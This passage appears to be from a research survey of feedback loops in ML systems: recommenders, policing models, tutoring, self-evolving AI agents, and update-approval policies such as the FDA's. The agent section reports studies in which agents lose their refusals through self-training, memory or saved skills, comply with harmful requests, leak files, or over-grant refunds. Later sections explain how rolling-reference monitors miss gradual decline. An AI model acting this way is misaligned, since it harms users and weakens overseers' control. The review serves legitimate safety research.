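In one version of the simulation, the system trained once and then ran for 50 steps, while in the other it retrained at each of 90 steps on all the choices so far. The researchers measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared it with the overlap under ideal recommendations, which rank items by their true value to the user. Some overlap is healthy, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

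After a single training, the extra overlap in users' choices was small and soon disappeared. With repeated training, it kept growing under every method except random recommendation, without a matching gain in users' satisfaction with their choices. The users who lost the most satisfaction tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. An average satisfaction score could therefore hide a serious loss for people with unusual tastes.

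Whether choices become narrower depends partly on how one measures variety. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which models online shopping, finds that heavier use of recommendations makes each person's purchases more varied but the whole population's less varied. For example, if ten people who each bought a different product all switch to the same three products, each person's variety triples while the number of different products sold falls from ten to three. In the simulation, some algorithms made shoppers much more alike and others made them slightly less alike.

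### Experiments on real platforms

Simulations can follow a feedback loop for any length of time, but they depend on assumptions about users. Field studies observe real users, but usually only for a short time. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes this tradeoff and reports that empirical findings on diversity often conflict.

One of the largest experiments found that updating a recommendation system made viewing less concentrated. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in 2025. A randomly chosen group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the rest received every improvement that engineers released. The study measured concentration as the sum of the squares of all the titles' shares, which is higher when a few titles dominate. With the updated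 system, this index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for viewing. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and hardly changed for the least popular half. Subscribers with the updated system also watched slightly more.

The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, attribute this to better algorithms getting more out of the same data, since a recommender falls back on hits when it has little data about other titles. This is a reason to doubt that recommenders always narrow what people watch. However, the experiment tested two months of engineering improvements, not the long-run effect of retraining on clicks. Both groups used systems that had learned from years of earlier recommendations, so the comparison would not reveal any narrowing common to both.

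An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform provides more direct evidence that briefly changing what people see can have lasting effects. In 2022 the platform ran a campaign in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. For a week, its system slightly boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users, stopping for each user once one had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

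Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The reminders produced the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content. If so, the recommender had been like a police department that never patrols one of its areas. The randomized design is strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase, but their explanation is less certain because users might also have changed their own habits. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder.

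If Luo and colleagues are right, the update improved the system as measured by viewing time but made it worse for anyone who wanted users to sleep more.

### When retraining settles in the wrong place

*Performative prediction* is the general name for prediction that changes the data it is meant to predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. As before, let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on an example z, a model θ_S is *performatively stable* when

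θ_S = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(z; θ).

The model has the lowest possible average error on the data it helped create, so retraining on that data gives back the same model.

The policing example shows how little this guarantees. Suppose all records come from patrols, the model is B's share of patrols, and each retraining sets it to B's share of the latest records. If crime rates are equal, every split is stable, even 99 to 1. If the rates are 10% and 11%, with B's the higher, only the two extremes are stable, and any other starting split drifts towards sending every patrol to B.

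Giving reported crime half the weight leaves one stable point, where B gets 53.6% of patrols. Retraining now corrects most of a bad initial allocation. If B begins with 80% of patrols, its share falls to 62% after one retraining and 56% after two. But its share never reaches the fair level of 52.4%, and a monitor that compared the model's predictions with incoming records would find nothing wrong.

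Prediction error can be low even when a system's decisions have badly distorted its data. If every patrol goes to one district and only patrols create crime records, a model that predicts all crime will occur in that district will match every new record. Retraining can then stop changing the model, and its accuracy on new data can be perfect, while the system gets further from its purpose.

### A tutor that underestimates some students

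The harm a feedback loop does can depend on whether an error is large enough to push the system past a tipping point. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026, *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*) study an automated tutor that estimates each student's ability from graded answers and chooses the next question to match. They suppose that the grader sometimes rejects correct answers from students who write in non-standard English. The tutor then underestimates these students and gives them easier questions, from which they may learn less.

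A simplified version of their model gives an exact threshold. A student of ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

s = 1/(1 + e^(−0.7(a − b))),

where ability and difficulty both run from 0 to 1. The tutor matches questions to its estimate of ability, so it is in effect aiming for a 50% success rate. If the grader rejects a share ε of correct answers, the tutor sees a success rate of only (1 − ε)s. It makes the questions easier until this reaches 50%, at which point the student's true success rate is 0.5/(1 − ε).

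In this version, students learn only from questions within 0.12 of their own ability. When a question is exactly 0.12 too easy, they get it right 52.1% of the time. Learning therefore stops once 0.5/(1 − ε) reaches 0.521, which gives

ε = 1 − 0.5/0.521 ≈ 0.04.

Below an error rate of 4%, the affected students get easier questions but learn as fast as everyone else. Above 4%, they stop learning, and forgetting reduces their ability by 0.2% at each step.

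Such a low threshold depends on assuming that a student who gets 52% of questions right learns at full speed and one who gets 53% right learns nothing. In the full simulation, learning fades gradually as questions become less suitable. Kamalov and colleagues simulated 10,000 students over 100 steps, with grading errors affecting a fifth of the students. They estimated ability in two ways, with a simple running estimate and with a neural network. The table shows how much less ability the affected students gained than the others.

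| Correct answers wrongly rejected | Shortfall with the simple estimate | Shortfall with the neural network | How much easier the network's questions were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.022 |
| 10% | 0.089 | −0.001 | 0.047 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.106 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.086 | 0.169 |

With the simple estimate, no error rate is safe, because the shortfall is already measurable at 1% and grows faster than the error rate. With the neural network, the pattern is much closer to a tipping point, because students lose almost nothing until the error rate reaches around 15%. The network's estimates were more accurate, which kept questions within a useful range despite more grading errors. Even so, the affected students got easier questions at every error rate in the table, so a loop that doesn't harm learning may still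 treat people unequally. This would be hard to detect from their recorded success rates, since the tutor adjusts the questions to keep those rates near its target.

There is some evidence that real graders reject correct answers because of second-language phrasing. In one test, three small language models graded 40 correct answers in standard English and a version of each rewritten with features typical of second-language writing. One model rejected two of the rewritten answers and none of the originals, while the other two accepted everything. Two rejections are too few to establish a rate, and nobody has yet shown that the whole feedback loop occurs among real students.

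The proposed remedy is to check low estimates of a student's ability from time to time. When an estimate has stayed well below the typical level for five steps, the tutor asks the student a slightly harder question. If the student answers correctly, the estimate rises to the level of that question. With the simple estimate and a 5% error rate, this cut the shortfall from 0.038 to 0.003.

Asking random questions a tenth of the time barely helped, leaving a shortfall of 0.035. Random patrols would solve the problem in the urn model because the police lack observations of the neglected area. The tutor has plenty of observations of the affected students, but some are wrong, and the grader makes the same mistakes on random questions as on any others. The harder questions work better because the tutor keeps the higher estimate after a student passes. This is safe only if passes are reliable, but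 one of the three graders accepted 30% of the *incorrect* answers in standard English and 25% of the rewritten ones.

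## How agents lose safe behaviour as they learn from their own work

AI agents can also learn from records they produced themselves. A *self-evolving agent* carries out a task, receives feedback and uses the result to change how it handles later tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it *misevolution* when this process takes an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

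They list four things that such an agent can change. It can change its model weights by training on tasks it sets itself, and its memory by saving notes on past work. It can add tools, which are programs it writes or downloads. It can also change its workflow, meaning the steps it follows and how it divides them among several copies of a model. Let S_i stand for all four before task i, τ_i for the record of what the agent did, and r_i for the feedback. The update rule is then

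S_{i+1} = f(S_i, τ_i, r_i).

Designers choose f to maximise the agent's performance across many tasks. Safe behaviour affects the updates only if the feedback measures it. An agent can therefore get better at its job while becoming more willing to carry out harmful requests. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of an agent's capability does not show that the agent is safe.

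### Changes to the weights

Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after training with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. In a coding model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. On a second set of more than 21,000 requests, the share fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points, which chance can't explain because the standard error is about 0.3 points.

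To see how the loss developed, the team trained two of the models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The smoothed curves slope clearly downwards, which is the study's best evidence of gradual loss. A seven-point loss over 20 checkpoints averages 0.35 points per checkpoint. That is between one and two of the 400 requests, well within the noise.

The four models had weak safeguards even before self-training, when they all gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of the requests. Two were base models, which have not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that start with strong safeguards.

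In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) studied three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained each model for 500 steps with two self-training methods and tested it on 520 harmful requests. With one method, refusals fell from 99.0% to 69.9% in a Qwen model, from 98.7% to 75.4% in a Gemma model and from 96.2% to 72.1% in a Llama model. The other method gave similar results. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, and the decline later levelled off. Even during the steepest part, they fell by at most about one point every ten steps, less than the standard error of a single test.

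It is less clear that self-evolution caused the decline. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems the 7-billion-parameter coding model had set itself. When they applied ordinary fine-tuning to the original model, using the coding model's correct solutions, the share of safe answers fell even further, to 52.25%. Training a model only for capability can apparently weaken its safeguards, whoever chooses the data. Self-evolution adds a practical problem, because training can continue without anyone reviewing the data or deciding to release a new version.

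An agent can also appear less safe because it has become better at completing tasks, including harmful ones. Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, while its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13% to 40.5%. Greater skill doesn't explain the whole increase in unsafe actions, because the trained agent also carried out harmful instructions that the original had explicitly refused.

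### Changes to memory

The largest loss of safe behaviour in the misevolution study came from an agent whose weights never changed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 software problems in three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without this memory and 54.4% with it. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which the judge decided it had produced working malicious code, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining quarter of requests in the run with memory, it wrote code that the judge did not count as a success. Meanwhile, the share of software problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%.

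This experiment compares only the start with the end, so the agent may have lost its caution evenly over the three rounds or all in one of them. The memory also made the prompt longer and came with an instruction to learn from past successes. Either of these changes could have affected the agent's behaviour, whatever the memories contained.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks and tested them on three sets of harmful tasks. Attack success rose in all 21 combinations of model and test. That pattern is too consistent to be chance, although some of the individual increases are small enough to be, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 17 to 23 out of 100 browser tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks without memories and 51% with them. When the researchers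 replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than their length.

The researchers attribute this to the fact that memories of successful work describe how to get things done and rarely when to refuse. Human reviewers examined the cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed most of them to this bias towards action. In simulated households, however, they attributed between 18% and 39% of the cases, depending on the model, to formatting. The memories had helped the agent format its plan correctly, so it completed a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to do.

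Zhao and colleagues also tested the agents after every 10 or 20 tasks as their memories grew. Attack success rose early and then stayed high, possibly because the agents retrieved only three memories at a time, so once a few relevant ones existed, adding more changed little. Retrieving more memories at once did make the agents less safe. In the longest run, which tested one model over more than 800 steps, attack success on 657 test cases rose from about 52% to 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as continuing degradation, but the standard error of each reading is about 1.9 points, so the rise is weak evidence of a steady decline in safety and better evidence that the agent did not recover.

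A single experience can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour looked stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it favoured refunds whatever the customer wanted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how agents store highly rated work and retrieve it for similar tasks, so that a tactic that succeeded in one situation can become a general habit.

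The logs make the refund explanation plausible, but ten queries per checkpoint are too few to show that nothing had changed before round 60. An agent that gave unsafe answers 10% of the time would have a 35% chance of a perfect score at any one checkpoint. The experiment also covered only one simulated setting, in which another language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

### Saved skills, tools and workflows

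Many coding agents now save procedures as *skills*, which are files of instructions for later jobs. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the procedure as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a new project, and the agent follows the saved skill and leaks the files.

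Mao and colleagues tested four agent programs, Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, with several methods of creating skills. Each run alternated malicious tasks with harmless ones. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of program and method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm on the new tasks. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the new tasks, compared with 1.5% when the earlier tasks had all been harmless.

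The low figure for harmless experience is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings. They tested whether an agent would carry out a harmful request, while Mao and colleagues tested whether it would cause harm during a harmless one. Ordinary experience seems to make agents more likely to comply with harmful requests without teaching them to cause harm unprompted.

The harm from skills also appeared early. In two combinations the team studied more closely, the rate was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Each figure comes from about 150 test tasks, which is enough to make the first rise clear, though the second could be chance.

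The evidence on tools does not measure a decline in safety. Shao and colleagues had agents write a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a riskier task where they could reuse it, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Agents without a saved tool might have made the same mistakes, but the researchers don't report results for such agents.

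To study workflows, the team used a program called AFlow to revise a coding agent's procedure 20 times to improve its performance. The share of requests for malicious code that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final procedure generated three answers and chose one, and the choosing step sometimes picked a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. The team tested safety only before the first revision and after the last.

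The table shows which experiments can distinguish gradual loss from a sudden one.

| What changed | Study | When the researchers tested safety | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shao and colleagues | every 10 of 200 steps | gradual decline |
| Weights | Liu and colleagues | repeatedly over 500 steps | fast decline, then levelling off |
| Memory of a coding agent | Shao and colleagues | before and after | unknown |
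| Memory of a service agent | Shao and colleagues | every 10 of 100 rounds | apparent jump |
| Memory of harmless tasks | Zhao and colleagues | every 10 or 20 tasks | early rise in harm, then a plateau |
| Saved skills | Mao and colleagues | after 0, 3, 6 and 9 malicious tasks | jump after the first three |
| Workflow | Shao and colleagues | before and after | unknown |

The evidence for gradual loss is therefore strongest in agents that retrain their weights. Memory can change behaviour much faster, because a new note can affect the next task. A monitor designed only for slow decline could miss such a sudden change or notice it late.

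### Remedies that researchers have tested

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the weights with a short round of safety training on 1,000 examples after self-training had finished. One model's share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. They conclude that the repair was incomplete, but the test used only 400 requests. The model gave 13 more safe answers after the repair and was five short of its original number, and these differences are too small to show how well the repair worked.

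Liu and colleagues try to prevent the loss during training. They identify the features that push a model towards refusing, fewer than 2% of its features, and penalise any update that changes how active they are. Switching these features off in the Llama model cut its refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. With the penalty, refusals stayed above 95% while the models improved about as much at their tasks as they did without it. The team reports the same result on a larger model and in runs of up to 5,000 steps.

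This method's side effects depend on the strength of the penalty, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In its test on the Llama model, refusals reached only about 90% at a strength of 0.5, so 0.8 is the more plausible setting for the main result. At 0.8, the model also refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

For agents that learn through memory, a simpler option is to tell them that their memories are "for reference only" and that they must decide for themselves. In the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested, this raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and cut attack success from 20.6% to 13.1%, with no loss on software problems, but most of the damage remained. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with misleading memories, finds that attack success drops substantially when the memories are removed altogether, though that also removes whatever the agent has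 learned.

Zhao and colleagues instead added examples of the agent refusing harmful tasks. This largely stopped the attack success rate from rising, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. The result fits their explanation, since an agent that copies its past actions will copy refusals too.

Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, which deletes unsafe steps from a skill when an agent saves it, and retires the skill if it later causes harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that a repaired skill still works. The table shows results from the new session on OpenClaw, averaged over two ways of writing skills.

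| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based security audit | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper, a set of runtime guards | 7.3% | 59.3% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task in 150, and SecureClaw left the agent able to complete many more harmless tasks. Even the version that judged only usefulness prevented most of the harm, so much of the benefit may come from being more selective about which skills to keep.

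*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three broad approaches: limiting which changes a system may make, counting safety when choosing which changes to keep, and developing defences alongside new attacks. Most of the remedies above belong to the first two. None has been tested over a long period on an agent that keeps changing its weights, memory, tools and workflow together. Such a test matters because a fix for one of these could still let the others drift.

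### Agents in real use

None of these studies measures the safety of agents as they learn from real users over months. Mao and colleagues used agent programs that people can install, but ran them all with the same underlying model, in isolated containers, on tasks written for the experiment. Zhao and colleagues used simulated environments and say it remains an open question how safety changes beyond 800 steps.

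*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and sped up over time. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they can't establish how often or how quickly live agents drift.

Companies that run such agents may have better evidence, but Darbari and colleagues, most of whom work at Nokia, note that records from live systems are often proprietary. They briefly report one result from an internal deployment where several components learned at once, but withhold the details. Tightening the release test for one component lowered the average quality score on 500 prompts from 2.78 to 2.60, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 3.15. This shows that changing one part of a working system can affect its overall quality, but the score doesn't measure safety.

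A falling refusal rate would be hard to interpret even with access to live records, because users might be making fewer harmful requests. Comparing the agent with a frozen copy would help here too, as long as the copy has an empty memory and both run in a sandbox where neither can do damage.

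## How a series of acceptable updates adds up to a large loss

Operators can test each new version of a system before releasing it, and keep the old version if the new one is too much worse. This stops any single update that does a lot of damage. But a long series of slightly bad updates can pass the same test, because each new version is compared with the previous one, which had already declined. Medical statisticians know this problem from drug trials.

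A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new drug is nearly as good as an established one. Researchers use it when the new drug has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects, that would justify a small loss of effectiveness. They first choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that the test will accept. The new drug passes if

estimated difference − 1.645 × standard error > −margin,

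where the difference is the new drug's success rate minus the old one's. Under this rule, a drug that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing.

*Bio-creep* is a gradual decline through a series of updates, each accepted as no worse than its predecessor within a margin. Suppose the established drug cures 80% of patients, a placebo cures 60%, and a new drug is accepted if its cure rate is no more than 5 percentage points below that of the current standard. A drug that cures 76% passes a large trial and becomes the standard treatment. The next trial compares a drug that cures 72% with the 76% drug, and the new drug passes too. By the fifth replacement, the standard treatment cures 60% of patients, the same as the placebo, although nobody made a mistake in any of the trials.

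### The same margin with two references

Suppose an AI system succeeds on 90% of tasks, and its operators accept any update that lowers the success rate by no more than one percentage point. If they compare each update with the current version (a rolling reference), the system can lose a point every time, and after 20 updates its success rate could be down to 70%. Comparing each update with the original version (a fixed reference) limits the total loss to one point, however many updates there are.

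The rule permits a loss of up to twenty points, but the likely loss is smaller, because a version that is a full point worse will usually fail the test. Suppose instead that each proposed version is half a point worse than the current one, and that the operators run both on the same 4,400 cases and get different results on 4% of them. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.04/4,400), or 0.30 points, and the proposed version passes about half the time. About ten of twenty such proposals would be accepted, for a total loss of about 5 points.

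With four times as many cases, the worse version passes 95% of the time, and the 20 proposals together lower performance by about 9.5 points. A larger test makes bio-creep worse here because it shows more reliably that each loss is smaller than the margin.

Bio-creep also requires that updates tend to be worse than what they replace. If improvements are as common as losses, the two roughly cancel out. But a feedback loop can push every update in the same direction, for example when a model trains on its own output and loses a little variety in each generation.

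Even when every version is compared with a fixed reference, repeated attempts can let a worse one pass. Suppose the operators test 20 different versions, each one point worse than the original, using fresh cases every time. If each version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This matters more for software than for drugs because a developer can propose a new version every week.

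### Approval policies for medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of medical AI agree in advance on how they would test changes, and then release without a new review any change that passed. The proposal did not specify the tests. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared several policies that could fill this gap. They took the idea of bio-creep from a 2008 paper by Thomas Fleming on non-inferiority trials.

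Updates to a diagnostic program can be judged by their effect on its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. Under one rule, an update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. Requiring an improvement doesn't prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline that a series of acceptable updates can cause. With a margin of 5 points, one update could lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, and the next could do the reverse. Both updates are acceptable, but together they lower each measure by 1.25 points.

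Two simple policies test each proposed version against an approved one. *Baseline* uses the first approved version, and *Reset* uses the latest. Each test has a 5% error rate, but neither policy limits the errors that build up over many tests.

The other two policies, BAC and BABR, aim to approve a version only if it is acceptable compared with several earlier approved versions. In BAC's case, this means all of them. On each measure, a new version must therefore satisfy

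new score ≥ best approved score so far − margin.

It must also beat each of the earlier versions on at least one measure.

Suppose the original version had a sensitivity of 90%, a later one reached 95%, and the current one has 94.5%. The table shows how far sensitivity can fall in the next version under a one-point margin, if specificity improves.

| Reference | Lowest acceptable sensitivity for the next version |
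|---|---|
| Original version | 89% |
| Current version | 93.5% |
| All approved versions | 94% |

A fixed reference would let the operators lose everything they had gained since release. A rolling reference protects most of the gains from any one update but permits a further loss with each update. Comparing with every approved version keeps each measure within one point of its best approved level.

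### Spending and earning an error budget

Feng and colleagues call it a *bad approval* when a policy approves a version that is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. Their first error rate, the *bad approval count*, is the expected number of bad approvals in the last W time steps:

BAC = E[bad approvals in the last W steps].

The BAC policy keeps this number below a chosen limit. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 and the window was 15 steps, which allows at most one bad approval per five windows on average.

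It does this through *alpha-investing*, in which each test uses up part of the limit. Testing a version with a 1% chance of wrongly approving it uses 0.01, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If one version arrives at each step and the policy divides the limit evenly, it can allow an error rate of a little over 1% per version, compared with 5% under Baseline and Reset. A lower error rate requires stronger evidence, so good updates take longer to pass.

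The policy allots one error rate to cover all the comparisons for a new version. It compares the new version with the oldest approved version first, and moves on to the next only if the new version passes. To be approved, a bad version must pass the first comparison that it should fail, and the chance of that is no higher than the allotted error rate.

The window prevents the budget from running out. Without it, the policy would never regain any of the budget it used. If it used half of what remained on each version, the tenth would be allowed an error rate of only 0.02%, and could pass only with a very large improvement or a very large test. But the window also weakens the guarantee, because a limit of 0.2 per 15 steps still permits about 2.7 bad approvals over 200 steps. Feng and colleagues accept that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing down good updates.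 They suggest that human experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

The BABR policy tolerates more errors when the system is also making proven progress. It designates an approved version as a *benchmark* if that version beats the previous benchmark in a test with no margin. It then limits the *bad approval ratio*,

E[bad approvals] / E[1 + new benchmarks],

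over the same kind of window, along with a matching ratio for versions that it wrongly designates as benchmarks. Each new benchmark earns more budget. With a limit of 0.2, three new benchmarks would raise the permitted number of bad approvals from 0.2 to 0.8. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to exploit, because a company could switch back and forth between two versions that are each better on one measure.

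### How the policies performed in simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times with a margin of 5 points. In the slow decline, the developer proposed alternating trades like those described above for 200 steps. In the rise and fall, proposed versions improved for 15 steps, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every 10 steps. In the third scenario, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset. In the last, each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The table shows sensitivity in percent. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

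| Policy | Slow decline (final) | Rise and fall (final) | Growing dataset (average over the run) | Large gains (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

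Reset showed clear bio-creep in the slow decline, approving about nine updates and losing around 7 points on both measures. BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost roughly one point. Baseline also did well, but only because the first version happened to be the best.

Baseline did poorly when versions improved and then declined. After the early improvements, nearly any version could beat the first one, so Baseline approved about 42 updates, with as many as 6.3 bad approvals in a 15-step window. Reset made almost no bad approvals and finished with the highest score, probably because the declining versions were worse on both measures and so failed the requirement to improve on at least one. A rolling reference therefore seems most dangerous when each update makes a real gain on one measure but a larger loss on another.

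BAC and BABR's caution lowered their sensitivity when the updates were good. On the growing dataset, they averaged 1.5 points below Reset and almost 10 points below the policy of approving everything. Every policy that allowed updates still ended above 95%, because the developer eventually proposed a version good enough to pass any of the tests.

The researchers designed the slow decline to produce bio-creep, so the result shows that a reasonable-looking policy can allow bio-creep, but not how often this happens in practice. The four scenarios also assume that the patient population stays the same.

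### When the population changes

A fixed reference can become outdated, and the resulting problem depends on whether the operators keep the original version's score or the version itself. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), a model trained in January 2008 to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews had an average error of 0.85 stars at first. Without updates, its error rose steadily to 1.15 stars over the following decade as the reviews changed.

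Suppose a new version has an error of 1.10 stars on the latest reviews. The original version does worse on the same reviews, so releasing the update would help. But the original's old score was 0.85, and users are getting worse predictions than they did in 2008. Comparing both versions on the new reviews is the right way to decide whether to release the update, but the comparison with the old score is still necessary for noticing that quality has fallen.

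The policies that control errors over a whole sequence can also fail when the population changes. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the quality of the versions rose and fell over time. BAC made almost no bad approvals as long as every proposed version stayed worse than the current one. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, it approved some that were only temporarily better. Its final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the first version. The gap averaged 2.5 points over the whole run, so the 14-point gap at the end partly reflects where the cycle happened to stop. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on either policy.

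Feng's later method offers a different guarantee. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to making no predictions at all, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. After each step, it multiplies a strategy's weight by

e^(−λ × loss),

where λ sets how quickly it learns, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. With the value used in the simulations, about 1.6, a strategy whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gives up about 15% of its relative weight at each step.

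The strategy that makes no predictions passes every case to someone else, such as a doctor, and incurs a fixed loss δ. It gives the method a safe option when every available version has become unreliable. Feng proves that the average loss can stay below δ plus a margin ε if the population changes by no more than a known amount at each step.

This guarantee allows for change, but it is looser in other ways. In the simulations, δ equalled the first version's loss and ε was 0.6δ, so the average loss could be up to 60% higher than the first version's. Because the limit applies to an average over time, good early results can offset a later decline. The method also requires a representative sample of correctly labelled cases at every step, which hospitals may not have.

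The method performed better in practice than its guarantee requires. Feng tested it on predicting deaths among intensive care patients, using ten years of hospital records. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every quarterly update did slightly better, at 0.075, but would have offered no protection if the updates had been bad.

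### Drift detectors with a moving reference

Many drift detectors compare recent data with slightly older data. They have the same weakness as the Reset policy, because the reference declines along with the system.

Suppose a detector monitors the system that loses 0.2 points a week on a 500-task test. It compares the system's average score over the latest four weeks with its average over the four weeks before. The expected gap is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points, however long the decline lasts. The standard error of this comparison is 0.95 points, so a typical alert limit of three standard errors would be 2.85 points. The measured gap might cross that limit by chance, but a longer decline doesn't make this more likely in any given week. If the detector always compared the latest four weeks with the last four weeks before the decline, the expected gap would reach the limit in week 16 of the decline.

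In general, if each window covers k weeks and the system loses s points a week, the gap is ks. The standard error is σ√(2/k), where σ is the noise in one weekly score. The average gap therefore exceeds three standard errors only if

s > 3√2 σ / k^1.5.

| Length of each window | Slowest decline that reaches the limit | Loss over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.71 points a week | 37 points |
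| 12 weeks | 0.14 points a week | 7 points |
| 26 weeks | 0.04 points a week | 2 points |

Hong's experiments with walking robots found a critical rate of drift too, although not necessarily for this reason.

Longer windows catch slower declines but take longer to fill and react more slowly to a sudden change. Alternatively, the detector can keep its windows short and use an older reference. If it compares the latest four weeks with a four-week period half a year earlier, the gap is 5.2 points, well above the limit. It could also use several references of different ages, as BAC does when it compares a new version with several old ones, though each extra comparison adds false alarms.

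With a moving reference, sudden losses also disappear from the comparison. If the system's score drops by 5 points in one week and stays there, the gap between the two four-week averages grows to 5 points after four weeks, then shrinks to zero by the eighth. If an operator misses or ignores the alert, the detector will soon show no problem. A fixed reference would keep showing the loss until someone repaired the system or deliberately chose a new reference.

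### What the FDA recommends

The FDA lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test them, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, manufacturers can release changes that follow it without a new submission. Congress added these plans to US law in December 2022. The main guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 edition keeps the plan's three parts. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

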